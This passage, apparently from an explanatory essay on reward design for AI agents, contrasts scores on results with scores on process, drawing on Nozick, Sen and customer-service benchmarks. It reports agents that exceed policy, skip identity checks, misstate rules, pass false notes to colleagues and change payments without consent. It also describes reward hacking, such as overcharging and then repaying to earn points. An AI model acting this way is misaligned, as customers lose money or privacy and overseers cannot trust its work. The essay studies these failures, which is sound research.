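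All of this assumes that the value of a path is a sum. Imagine a lock with 20 switches, each with one correct setting. If someone tells you which switches are right, a single attempt reveals the combination. If you learn only how many are right, about 20 well-chosen attempts are enough. But if you learn only whether the lock opened, you may need about a million. Ren and Xie prove that the number of recordings needed for learning can grow exponentially like this when a path succeeds only if every step does. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows another exponential gap in a problem with only two steps, where the system collects its own data and the rewards have a more complicated form.

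The reassuring result is also little help with language models that write one token at a time. Jia and colleagues point out that the state of such a model contains all the text so far. Each state can therefore be reached by only one path, so covering the states is as hard as covering the paths. Having all the text in the state makes it possible to judge a proof from its final state, but it also removes the advantage in data.

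Models such as R1 can learn from results anyway because they don't start by guessing at random. If a model already solves a problem one time in ten, it needs about ten attempts on average to find a success.

### Proofs, patches and lucky fixes

Checking the final answer doesn't work for proofs. An attempt to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational can end with that correct statement even if everything before it is nonsense. The reward for a system that writes proofs must therefore depend on the argument. Lean can check formal proofs, but many proofs are written in ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supply step-by-step supervision for checking those.

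A program can test a coding agent's results, but the tests are incomplete. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) train an agent to fix reported bugs in real software. The basic reward is 1 if the agent's patch passes a hidden set of tests. They object that an agent that reproduces the bug and checks its fix gets the same reward as one that ignores a failing check and submits anyway. The agent also learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, so they train only on tasks it can already solve sometimes. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) add that their agents may take hundreds of steps before the tests pass or fail, and the result doesn't show which steps helped.

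Peng and colleagues have a language model read the agent's whole path and score it on seven criteria. One concerns the fix itself and counts for 15% of the score. The other six concern how the agent checked its own work, such as whether its tests reproduce the reported problem. The judge lowers the score if the agent ignores error messages, but not just because they appear, since errors are normal while exploring.

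With this reward, the agent fixed 69.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500. But an agent rewarded only for test results, with a better method of choosing which attempts to learn from, fixed about 69%. So the process score added little to the number of bugs fixed. It may have made the fixes more robust, but the benchmark can't show this because it also counts lucky fixes as successes.

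Other developers use process scores only to divide up the credit for a result. In a common training method called GRPO, the agent attempts a task several times, and every action in an attempt gets the same credit, based on how the attempt compares with the others. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies this credit by a weight for each action. The weights are always positive and average 1. If a successful attempt earns 1 per action, four actions might get 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, which still add up to 4. In a failed attempt, the more promising actions get a smaller penalty, but because the weights are positive, process scores can never turn that penalty into a reward.

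This improved on GRPO by an average of 10.6 points across nine combinations of tasks and models. Training on the process signal alone was much less reliable. In one set of question-answering tasks, a small model scored 31.7% before training, 36.4% with GRPO and 43.4% with the weights, but 0% with only the process signal.

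## What does a score on the result leave out?

More thorough tests would catch some of coding agents' lucky fixes, but no check of the shop's database would show whether the customer agreed to her refund. Philosophers and economists have studied cases like the refund for decades, mostly with examples about property and manners. Researchers who test AI agents have recently begun to count such cases.

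### Gifts and thefts

In *Distributive Justice*, Nozick (1974) asks when it is just for people to own what they own. On an end-state principle, the answer depends only on who has how much. Utilitarians who pick the distribution with the most total happiness use such a principle, as do egalitarians who pick the most equal one. On a historical principle, the answer also depends on how people came to have what they have. In Nozick's own historical theory, people are entitled to a thing if they justly acquired it when nobody owned it, if someone entitled to it freely passed it on to them, or if they received it to put right an earlier injustice.

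His simplest example is a thief. The victims could have given the thief their money as a present, and everyone would then have exactly what they have now. That doesn't entitle the thief to the money, because the victims didn't give it.

Nozick contrasts justice with logic. If someone could derive a statement from true premises by valid steps, the statement is true, whether or not anyone has. But a distribution that could have come about by just steps may in fact have come about by theft. Similarly, a mathematician who needs a theorem only needs some valid proof to exist, but a shop needs the customer to have actually agreed to a refund.

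Nozick points out that most people already think historically about punishment. To judge whether a prisoner's poor share of life's goods is fair, we ask what the prisoner did. Nozick argues that the same goes for desirable things, using the example of a socialist who believes that workers are entitled to what they produce. Suppose a society has the numbers of rich and poor people that the socialist wants, but the owners of capital have the workers' rightful share and the workers have the owners' share. The socialist would still call it unjust. So the distinction doesn't depend on Nozick's more controversial views, such as his claim that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour.

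Nozick thinks that looking at more moments doesn't help if each moment is described in the same limited way. Suppose Ann has $100 and Ben has nothing, and a day later Ann has $60 and Ben has $40. The balances at every moment are the same whether Ann gave Ben the money or Ben stole it. A score on the final balances therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can a sum of daily scores or a path-dependent reward that receives only balances. A reward of any form can use a fact only if the states or actions include it.

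### Who took the best chair?

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) draws a related distinction in economics between a *culmination outcome*, which is the bare result, and a *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes the process of choosing. At a garden party, you would be delighted if the host led you to the most comfortable chair, but you wouldn't rush over and take it yourself. You end up in the same chair either way, so the culmination outcome is the same, but the comprehensive outcome differs because it includes who chose the chair.

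Suppose you like the best chair most, but you pick a worse one when you are free to choose. This will puzzle an observer who records only culmination outcomes (here, who ends up in which chair). Your choice makes sense once the options are described as "take the best chair" and "leave it for someone else". Sen argues that people can still be choosing the option they rank highest, provided that the description of each option includes the act of choosing.

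The example doesn't show why the act matters. You might worry about what the other guests will think, which is another result, or you might think it wrong to grab the best seat even if nobody notices.

Sen's approach is easy to apply to rewards. It adds a record of consent to the state and uses a reward that ranks a refund with consent above one without it. Nozick's theory instead specifies which steps are permitted and accepts whatever they lead to. In his most famous example, a million people buy tickets to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who receives 25 cents per ticket and ends up with $250,000. If the original distribution was just and everyone paid freely, Nozick sees no reason to object to the new one, however unequal it is.

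Software that blocks every refund until the customer confirms it resembles Nozick's approach more closely. If a refund without consent loses 1 point and a quickly closed case earns 2, an assistant trained on the total can score higher by not asking the customer, but the software would still block the refund.

### Five facts that the ending can hide

A developer who wants to record the relevant history has to decide what counts as relevant. Consent, honesty, promises, fair turn-taking and the repair of harm each need a different record.

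A record of consent has to include what the customer agreed to and when, so that a program can compare it with what the agent then did. A yes-or-no entry was enough to tell the two refunds apart, but it would not have helped in one test that Cao and colleagues examined, where a customer agreed to pay $69 for a flight change and the agent charged $209. The more detailed record restores most of what matters, although it won't show that a customer misunderstood the question.

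A score on the result can miss deception. If two customers buy the same kettle at the same price, but the assistant falsely told one of them that the sale would end that night, their orders are identical and get the same score. To detect the false statement, a judge needs to see what the assistant wrote and the information it had at the time, including the sale's real end date. A transcript that includes the assistant's search results contains both, but it may not show whether the assistant meant to mislead the customer or misread the date. A developer can still penalise the false statement, since it harms the customer's decision either way, but a reward that treats lies as worse than mistakes would need evidence about the assistant's reasons.

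Suppose two customers receive their refunds on a Friday, but the assistant had promised one of them Wednesday. A list of open promises would show the difference. The software adds a promise when the assistant makes it, and removes it when the assistant keeps it or the customer says it no longer matters. This works well for promises that are due during the conversation. If the assistant says a colleague will call tomorrow, nobody can know at the end of the conversation whether that will happen. The developer has to delay the score or settle for checking that the assistant scheduled the call.

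Judging whether people take turns fairly requires much less information. Two nurses, Ana and Ben, share a ward where one of them has to work each Christmas. This year's rota assigns Ana. That is fair if Ben worked last Christmas and unfair if Ana did, so the state only has to record who worked last. With more nurses, a tally of the Christmases each has worked would be enough. Nozick would call this an end-state principle, because it balances amounts over time and ignores how they arose. A reward can therefore need memory without being historical in his sense. The tally also fails in exactly the cases he cares about. If Ana volunteered for both Christmases in return for a free summer, she has no complaint, and the record would need to include that agreement.

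Finally, an assistant might overcharge a customer by $50 on Monday and return the money on Friday. Her balance is then the same as if nothing had happened. A log would record the error and the repayment, but it wouldn't be enough to determine whether $50 was adequate compensation. Nozick asks whether the victims of an injustice should be compared with how they would have fared without it, or with how they would have fared if compensation had come promptly. Both comparisons involve events that never took place. If the customer missed a cheap flight that week because she was $50 short, then even with a perfect record of the path, someone has to judge whether she would have bought the ticket.

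If the bonus for repairing a harm is larger than the penalty for causing it, an assistant can earn points by overcharging people and then paying them back. Similarly, a runner who wants to beat today's time tomorrow can make that easier by running slowly today.

### Correct bookings, broken rules

Researchers measure how often agents reach the correct result through a bad process by having them serve simulated customers, keeping the conversations that end correctly, and checking those for breaches of the agents' instructions. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) automated the search for breaches with a tool called AgentPex. A language model extracts explicit rules from the agent's instructions, using a separate call for each kind of rule, and then grades the conversation against them. They ran it on 424 conversations about airline bookings, shop orders and phone plans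 from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect result in 58 conversations. AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them, or 83%.

For example, in one of these conversations, a customer named Sophia has seven flight reservations and suspects that she booked some by mistake. The agent finds the clashes and cancels two reservations at her request. AgentPex deducts points because the agent sent her text in the same message as a request to the booking software, which its instructions forbade. The agent also told her that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which counts as a subjective comment, and didn't reload the bookings to confirm that the cancellations had gone through.

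Sophia has little to complain about. Claude broke the rule against mixing text with software requests 449 times, which is 62% of the 723 breaches in its conversations. Sharma and colleagues appear to report that this breach occurred in 128 of Claude's 140 conversations. If so, only 12 conversations were free of it, and at least 46 of the 58 successes would contain it. Nearly all of the 48 flagged successes would then include a breach that the customer would never notice, and readers could learn almost nothing from the 83% figure about how often an agent wronged someone.

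The test applied earlier to the customer's consent is useful here too. If the result was right, could anyone who learned the whole story still object on their own behalf? Claude sometimes added prices itself when its instructions required a calculator, and in one case it correctly wrote that $248 and $259 make $507. The rule is meant to prevent wrong sums, so nobody has grounds to object to a right one. But a customer who paid more than she had agreed to could object, even if the database showed the price the benchmark expected.

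Some breaches are harder to classify. Seven times, o4-mini changed an account without the required identity check. If the caller was the account holder, nobody lost anything. But the account holder relies on that check to keep strangers out, and could reasonably object that the agent would have let one in.

A plain count of breaches would hide this. On AgentPex's score for following the required workflow, o4-mini got 80.6 out of 100, compared with 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude. It never mixed text with a tool call, but it was the only one of the three to skip authentication. Using such scores as a training reward could favour an agent that formats its messages correctly over one that checks the user's identity.

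The tool seems fairly accurate. People checked only 13 of its reported violations, all from one of the three domains, and agreed with every one. Deciding how much weight each violation deserves is harder. Sharma and colleagues ask for instructions that separate mandatory rules from advice, and warn that developers will ignore a tool that reports matters of style alongside security failures.

### Misled customers and unkept commitments

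The checks used by Cao and colleagues, which disqualified 27% to 78% of reported successes on τ-bench, are closer to what customers care about. The agents were GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and each attempted every task four times. In the shop tasks, GPT-5 got the right result in 79% of attempts, and did so without failing any check in 58%. Mistral got the right result more often than Kimi (68% to 61%), but less often without failing a check (16% to 27%). Repeat customers would also care about consistency. GPT-5 got the right result on all four attempts in 58% of the shop tasks, but did so without failing any check in only 24%.

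Because an AI judge applied the checks, the researchers read every airline success it flagged. They agreed with the judge in 30 of 32 cases for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral. The judge therefore rarely raised a false alarm, but nobody reviewed the successes it passed, so we can't tell from this exercise how many breaches it missed.

The 32 GPT-5 cases contained several different faults, and some had more than one:

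| What GPT-5 did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Took or offered an action that the policy didn't allow | 13 |
| Misstated the policy | 11 |
| Failed to carry out an action that the customer had confirmed | 7 |
| Left a question unanswered | 4 |
| Gave wrong data, such as an incorrect fare | 2 |

Misstating the rules and failing to do what was agreed both let the customer down. The largest group is more mixed and includes needless transfers to a human colleague, which mostly waste time, and unauthorised offers of compensation, which cost the airline money and may treat other passengers unfairly.

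In one case, a customer complains about a delayed flight and falsely says she is a Gold member. GPT-5 looks up her profile, which lists her as a regular member, but then passes her to a human colleague with a note that calls her a Gold member and asks for an exception. The benchmark gives full marks because the agent looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. The final database doesn't record what the agent told the colleague, who could trust the note and give her compensation she isn't due.

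Kimi moved another customer's flight correctly in the database but told him that one leg departed at 5 p.m., when it departed at 11 p.m. He had also asked for his refund to go to a travel certificate. When the booking system rejected the certificate, Kimi switched to his gift card without asking. The gift card matched the benchmark's expected result, so this conversation too scored as a complete success.

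The hand check also found faults in the test. In one conversation, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation. GPT-5 rightly refuses, but tries to transfer her to a colleague after she has said she doesn't want that. Later it finds her a new flight for $186. The program that plays the customer accepts and ends the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 can't book the flight. GPT-5 still gets full marks because the task expected an unchanged database, and it would have scored zero if it had booked the flight she wanted.

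The agent was at fault for ignoring her wish not to be transferred, but the simulator caused the missing booking. Cao and colleagues count the conversation as a confirmed case because of the transfer. They describe a second conversation in which the simulator lost a booking in the same way, so the seven unexecuted actions in the table partly reflect a flaw in the simulation. The example also shows that a result score can err in the other direction, by penalising an agent that serves a customer in a way the test's designer hadn't foreseen.

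### When the law requires a step

A score on the result can miss a step that the law requires. Suppose a customer phones an American bank to report a transaction she didn't authorise. If the bank wants written confirmation, federal rules require it to tell her so during the call and give her the address to send it to. Two agents could file identical disputes even if only one gave this notice, and a customer who didn't get it may never send the letter.

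*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from duties like this one. It has 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The researchers turned regulations into 53 rules and linked each rule to evidence that a conversation should contain. A program checks things like the order of events, and an AI judge checks what the agent said. Seven models attempted every task once, for 840 runs in total.

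The agents got the right result in 69% of runs but passed on both result and process in only 14%. In 55% of runs, they got the right result but failed on process. These runs, which Yu and colleagues call false passes, make up 80% of those that a result score would have accepted. In banking, the agents got the right result in 94% of runs and passed both checks in 6%.

These rates are so high partly because the standard is strict. A single failed requirement fails the run, even if the judge rates it minor. If a task had ten requirements and an agent met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten in about 35% of runs.

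One rule in the insurance tasks requires the agent to read a summary of the policy before checking whether the caller has authority to report a claim. Yu and colleagues state that this order comes from company procedure, not the regulations. Agents broke the rule in 47 of the 466 false passes. In one of these, the agent never checked the caller's authority, which matters much more to the policyholder than the order of the two look-ups.

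Tests of GPT-5.4 show how much the total depends on the choice of rules. Normally, the agent drafts a request, the customer confirms it, and the software submits it. GPT-5.4 passed both checks in 25 of 120 runs this way. When it could submit requests itself, it passed in only 1 of 120, largely because the rules still prohibited agents from submitting them. With that prohibition removed, 9 runs passed. When the researchers also removed the checks that the customer had confirmed the request first and that the agent had submitted what the customer confirmed, 22 passed.

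Yu and colleagues conclude that the original gap depended on the scoring. That is fair for the prohibition, which makes no sense once the agent is allowed to submit, but the other checks protect the customer's consent. The 13 runs that passed only after the researchers removed those checks may include requests that customers never approved, as well as some they approved in a form the checks didn't detect.

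An expert's review of 120 conversations suggests that the AI judge misses more breaches than it invents, so it isn't obviously too harsh. The published accuracy figures imply that the judge failed 87 conversations, including 4 the expert would have passed, and passed 33, including 10 the expert would have failed. The researchers had used these same conversations to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new ones may be lower. The reviewers were software engineers, not lawyers, so a failed check shows a breach of the researchers' reading of a regulation and not necessarily of the law.

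### Do newer models behave better?

These studies don't use the latest agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and GPT-5 and o4-mini from 2025. *CXBENCH* includes newer models and an old one, so it gives some idea of the trend.

| Model | Right result | Right result and process | Share of right results that failed on process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 68% |
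| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 96% |

GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and GPT-5.4 mini got the right result about equally often, but the newer model passed both checks six times as often. The two Qwen models scored the same on results, and the later version did better on process, though with 120 runs each that difference could be chance. Result scores alone would have shown no progress in either pair.

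Models may therefore be getting better at following procedures, and we probably can't infer much about the best current agents from the rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-5. Yu and colleagues used the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra only as judges. But the most recent agents tested, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, still failed on process in about seven in ten of their successful runs.

These experiments show how often a result score would have rewarded a conversation that contained a breach. None of them trained an agent on its results and then measured its conduct, so they don't show whether such rewards make breaches more common. There is some reason to expect that they do, because an agent that skips a required notice gets the same reward for less work. But the tested models had been through many kinds of training, and the studies don't separate the effects of each.

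### Right answers from the wrong sources

An agent can also wrong someone by what it reads. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) covers questions that an agent has to answer from company records, some of which are off limits. For example, could an employee called Morgan have known on 5 March that a client was likely to leave? An agent might answer yes because it found the client in a report dated 12 March. The client was at risk, but the report didn't exist on 5 March, so Morgan couldn't have read it.

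Flynt describes agents that reach a true answer by using evidence they shouldn't have used, or without looking where they should have. The test for objections separates these cases too. If an agent answers one user's question by reading another user's stored conversations, the second user has a complaint even if the answer is correct and nobody finds out. If it searches only one of several archives and then says that no report on an incident exists, it has been careless, but nobody has a complaint if the guess is correct.

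*GroundEval* uses a fixed program to check the agent's searches and the documents it opened. In one example, the agent never opened the document its answer depended on. Two AI judges gave the answer at least 0.85 out of 1, while the program gave it 0. Flynt reports case studies, which don't show how common such answers are.

The program can do this only because it has the date of every document and the rules about who may read it, as well as a log of what the agent did. Even with a complete transcript, a judge couldn't detect a privacy breach without information about which files were private.

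### Good work, no result

In the customer-service studies, agents often get the right result by a faulty process. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern among agents that browse the web, fill in forms and shop online. The paper's AI verifier gives each attempt two scores. The process score is the share of points the agent earns on a list of criteria for the task. The outcome score is yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

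An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it without a password gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. This happens often on real websites. GPT-5 succeeded on process in 65% of attempts and on outcome in 49% on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, and in 64% and 40% on WebTailBench.

"Process" here mostly means competent work given the obstacles, whereas in *CXBENCH* it means doing what the rules require. An agent could fully meet the first standard and still fail the second by skilfully completing a purchase that nobody had authorised. Rosset and colleagues deal with some such cases under outcome. If the agent buys a warranty the user didn't ask for, the attempt usually fails on outcome but loses only some of its process points. Rates of "process success" from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking what each paper counts.

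People also agree less about process than about outcome. At least two people judged each of 106 attempts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.53 and 0.57 for outcome and between 0.36 and 0.45 for process. The verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

People made mistakes even when judging outcomes. After seeing the verifier's reasoning, they changed about 17% of their initial verdicts on outcomes. Nearly all of these changes were from success to failure, after the verifier had pointed out a mistake they had missed. A reward model trained on the initial verdicts would have learned to accept those mistakes.

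## What do people's comparisons of paths teach a reward model?

A developer who wants to protect the customer's consent could show raters two whole conversations and ask which they prefer, but that alone won't produce a reward that depends on the path. Raters supply only a choice, so the developer has to assume a formula that connects the choice to the reward, and that formula limits what the reward model can learn.

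In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) have people watch one path at a time and grade it, for example as bad, neutral or good. The reward they fit to these grades is still a discounted sum of step rewards, so it can't properly capture a rater's rule about the order of steps unless the state records that order.

Since Christiano and colleagues published their method in 2017, researchers have usually assumed that people compare the *partial returns* of two segments. A segment is a stretch of a path, and its partial return is the sum of its step rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the two sums into the probability that a person prefers one segment to the other. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O* that most of the literature relies on this formula, although people's choices also depend on how good the end of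 a segment is.

### A van going the wrong way

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move until it reaches its destination, which is five moves away. In one clip it makes two moves towards the destination, and in another it makes two moves away. Both partial returns are −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

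Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a case like this to argue that people respond to *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best available decisions. Let V(s) be the highest total that the van can still get from state s. When nothing happens by chance:

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

towards the destination: −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0

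away from it: −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4

With a gap of 4, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip. If people choose this way and the developer fits partial returns anyway, the model can fit the choices only by assigning higher rewards to moves near the destination. A van trained on those rewards may then get more reward by lingering there.

Regret also treats luck differently. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one in a million chance of winning $1 million, so it pays out $1 on average. Buying it is a bad decision with a regret of $1, whether or not it wins. But a clip in which the ticket wins has a partial return of $999,998, so the standard formula predicts that people will strongly prefer it to a clip of someone who kept the $2. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that training or how researchers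 ask the question can influence which they judge.

If raters judge only results, their choices may not show whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a safe option gives 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning 9 or losing 10. A rater who always picks the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last. The ranking is the same if the prize is 11, although the gamble is worth taking only when the prize is above 10. A rater who judged decisions would reveal the difference. (If raters sometimes make mistakes, the frequency of their mistakes also carries some information about the size of the gaps.)

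Another problem arises even when raters make such mistakes. Adding 2 to every reward in the van's task makes each move earn 1 point instead of losing 1. The difference in total reward between any two clips of equal length stays the same, so the formula makes the same predictions, even though the van now earns the most by never arriving.

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game to test both formulas on people. A van on a ten-by-ten grid earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Each move costs 1 or 2, depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks adjust this by 1. Participants recruited online learned these amounts as dollars, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing participants who seemed inattentive or confused, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

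On choices not used for fitting, the prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, where lower is better. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made. Regret did better than partial return, but neither formula predicted individual choices well. Regret also produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from, while both methods produced it when there were many.

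The game involved no chance, so the study didn't test how people judge lucky gamblers. The participants also knew that the aim was to make money. Their choices show how people judge progress towards a goal they have been given, which is different from valuing a path for its own sake.

Regret doesn't make the reward path-dependent, either. V is itself a sum of step rewards, so a developer who switches to regret interprets people's choices differently but still learns a reward that ignores anything about the path that the state doesn't record.

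### What raters expect to happen next

The regret formula assumes that raters can tell good decisions from bad ones. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume only that raters have some expectation about the future, right or wrong, and add it to the partial return:

score = partial return + V(final state)

Here V is the rater's estimate of the reward still to come. A developer who fits r and V together can separate what a person wants from what the person believes. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believes that the robot can leave through one wall and come back in through the opposite one, and so rates all four corners highly. The two make different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed many comparisons for such a small grid, about 15,000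 of very short paths, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Learning was faster when both paths ended in the same state, because the expected future is then the same for both and cancels out. The two kettle refunds end in the same state, so a preference for the refund with consent can't come from a belief that its final state leads to a better future. It could still come from a belief about the assistant, since a rater may think an assistant that ignores one customer's answer will ignore the next customer's too.

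In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that people's beliefs about a system affect their choices. They give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who favours it may send an imperfect driver over the edge. In their experiment, 46 people watched a video of a self-driving car that drove well, and another 46 watched it drift across lanes and crash. Everyone then compared clips of legal driving in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. The people who had seen the crashes chose the cautious car more often. The effect was small, and a third group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either group.

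Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the system currently does. Assmus and colleagues also expect raters to judge from the system's current behavior. Their formula adds an estimate of how well things will go if the system keeps behaving as it does now. Someone who has watched the system can estimate this more easily than they can work out the best possible continuation.

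The same problem arises when people judge half-finished reasoning. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that raters imagine how the reasoning will continue and can reverse their preference if their guess is more pessimistic. They apply regret to language models and report better results on mathematics benchmarks and human preference data.

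Developers can also ask raters for the reasons behind their choices. Many different step rewards fit the same choices, so in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model learns to predict both the rater's choice and the reasons the rater selected. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also adds reasons to comparisons. Both methods still score a path by adding up its step rewards. A rater could give "the customer hadn't agreed" as a reason, but the reward could use it only if the state recorded the customer's answer.

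### Rewards with a memory

A reward model can learn what to remember. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a hidden memory h to the step reward:

score = R(s₀, a₀, h₁) + R(s₁, a₁, h₂) + …

hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The function δ updates the memory at every step. The designer of a reward machine chooses the memory and its updates by hand, but here a neural network learns both from scores for whole paths. In one task, a treasure is worth nothing until the agent has picked up a key in another zone, and the state contains only the agent's position. A model without memory predicted the scores of new paths with an average squared error of 7.8, compared with 0.4 for the best design that also predicted step rewards well. That design's memory had separate regions for paths with and without the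 key, although nobody had labelled the key.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the learned memory as part of the state. These agents did about as well as agents given the true reward and hidden facts. But a program supplied all the scores, so the experiments show only that a network can recover a consistent rule about the past. The researchers note that with human raters, the memory could also represent a rater's mood or biases. For example, a network can learn a peak-end effect from raters' labels as easily as it can learn their concern for consent.

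Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, also give each step a weight:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each reward r can depend on everything up to that step, and each weight w can depend on the whole segment, including later steps. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, the formula becomes the ordinary partial return.

Take two paths whose steps score 5, 9, 4 and 5, 4, 9. Their totals are equal, but suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6:

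5, 9, 4: 1 + 1.8 + 2.4 = 5.2

5, 4, 9: 1 + 0.8 + 5.4 = 7.2

The model now predicts that 88% of people will prefer the path that ends well. However, Kim and colleagues use the weights only to predict choices. They train the agent on the unweighted rewards, so both paths in the example earn 18 again. A model can therefore predict a preference for good endings that the agent has no reason to satisfy, unless the individual rewards also reflect that preference. Ignoring the preference is an advantage if it was a bias. Kim and colleagues suggest future work on using the weights in training.

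They compared three learned rewards on simulated robots, using between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task that they made themselves. The first column of results is for agents trained on the benchmark's own reward. The scores are averages over several tasks, and higher is better.

| Task | Benchmark's reward | Step reward | Reward with a learned memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
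| Finding a way through a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The reward with a learned memory uses the design by Early and colleagues. It was only slightly better than a step reward in the maze and worse with the robot arm, so memory can't be the whole explanation for the Preference Transformer's results. The evidence for memory is clearer in a task where a one-legged robot learned from 300 comparisons to do two backflips in a single jump. The reward has to track the number of rotations, and an agent with a step reward failed to learn the trick.

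In the maze, the learned reward rose as the robot approached the goal. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned reward matches what people want. But the raters may have preferred clips of the robot nearing the goal because they expected it to get there. If so, the model has learned their expectation as if it were a reward.

Developers who know which events matter don't need a network to discover them. *RLAF* (2025) replaces human raters with an automaton, similar to a reward machine, that generates preferences based on the order of events. *CRED* (2026) learns how much weight people give to features of the whole path. One such feature could be whether the customer agreed before the booking. Comparisons would then determine how much that agreement counts, but the developer must think to include it.

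### When a means becomes an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice is the same in both cases, but the assistant should cook more vegetables in the first and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

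Comparisons of paths are ambiguous in the same way, and a small mistake in interpreting them can have severe consequences. Marklund and colleagues show this with the earlier example, in which an agent waits about 100 steps, passes through a middle state worth −1 and reaches a goal worth 20, for an average of about 0.19 per step.

The middle state is unpleasant but promising. Its value, measured against waiting, is the 19 points the agent is about to earn minus two steps' worth of average earnings, or about 18.6. Now suppose the learned reward is 90% true reward and 10% value:

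| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The learned reward is almost perfect at the goal and off by only about 2 in the middle. But under it, an agent that stays in the middle collects 0.96 per step, while one that completes rounds collects about 0.21. Training therefore favours staying, the worst thing the agent can do under the true reward. With these numbers, a mixture containing just over 6% value is enough to cause this. If the goal is worth 200 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, 0.6% is enough.

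Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, in this environment, the behaviour that earns the most learned reward earns the least true reward if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. This holds however small a share of value the learned reward contains.

They also prove that ordinary comparisons can produce the mistake. Suppose raters compare two clips that start in the same state and last one step. The starting reward is the same for both, so raters who look ahead choose by the values of the states where the clips end. A developer who assumes the raters are comparing partial returns will mistake these values for rewards. If the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals each state's value plus a constant. In the example, the agent would collect about 18.6 for every step in the middle. More labels of the same kind don't help,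 because the error is in the formula. From longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

Rewarding progress can be harmless if the developer rewards only changes in value, as with the earlier rewards for changes in the chance of success. The agent then gets a bonus of 18.6 for reaching the middle state and no further bonus for staying there. A reward based on regret also discourages staying, since it penalizes the agent by about 1.2 per step. But Marklund and colleagues cite later experiments by Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this penalty.

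The example works only if the agent can't often return to the states with high rewards but can often return to a promising state with a low reward. Games can meet both conditions, as they did for the agent at the top of the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* and for another in *Private Eye* that kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward models to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires.

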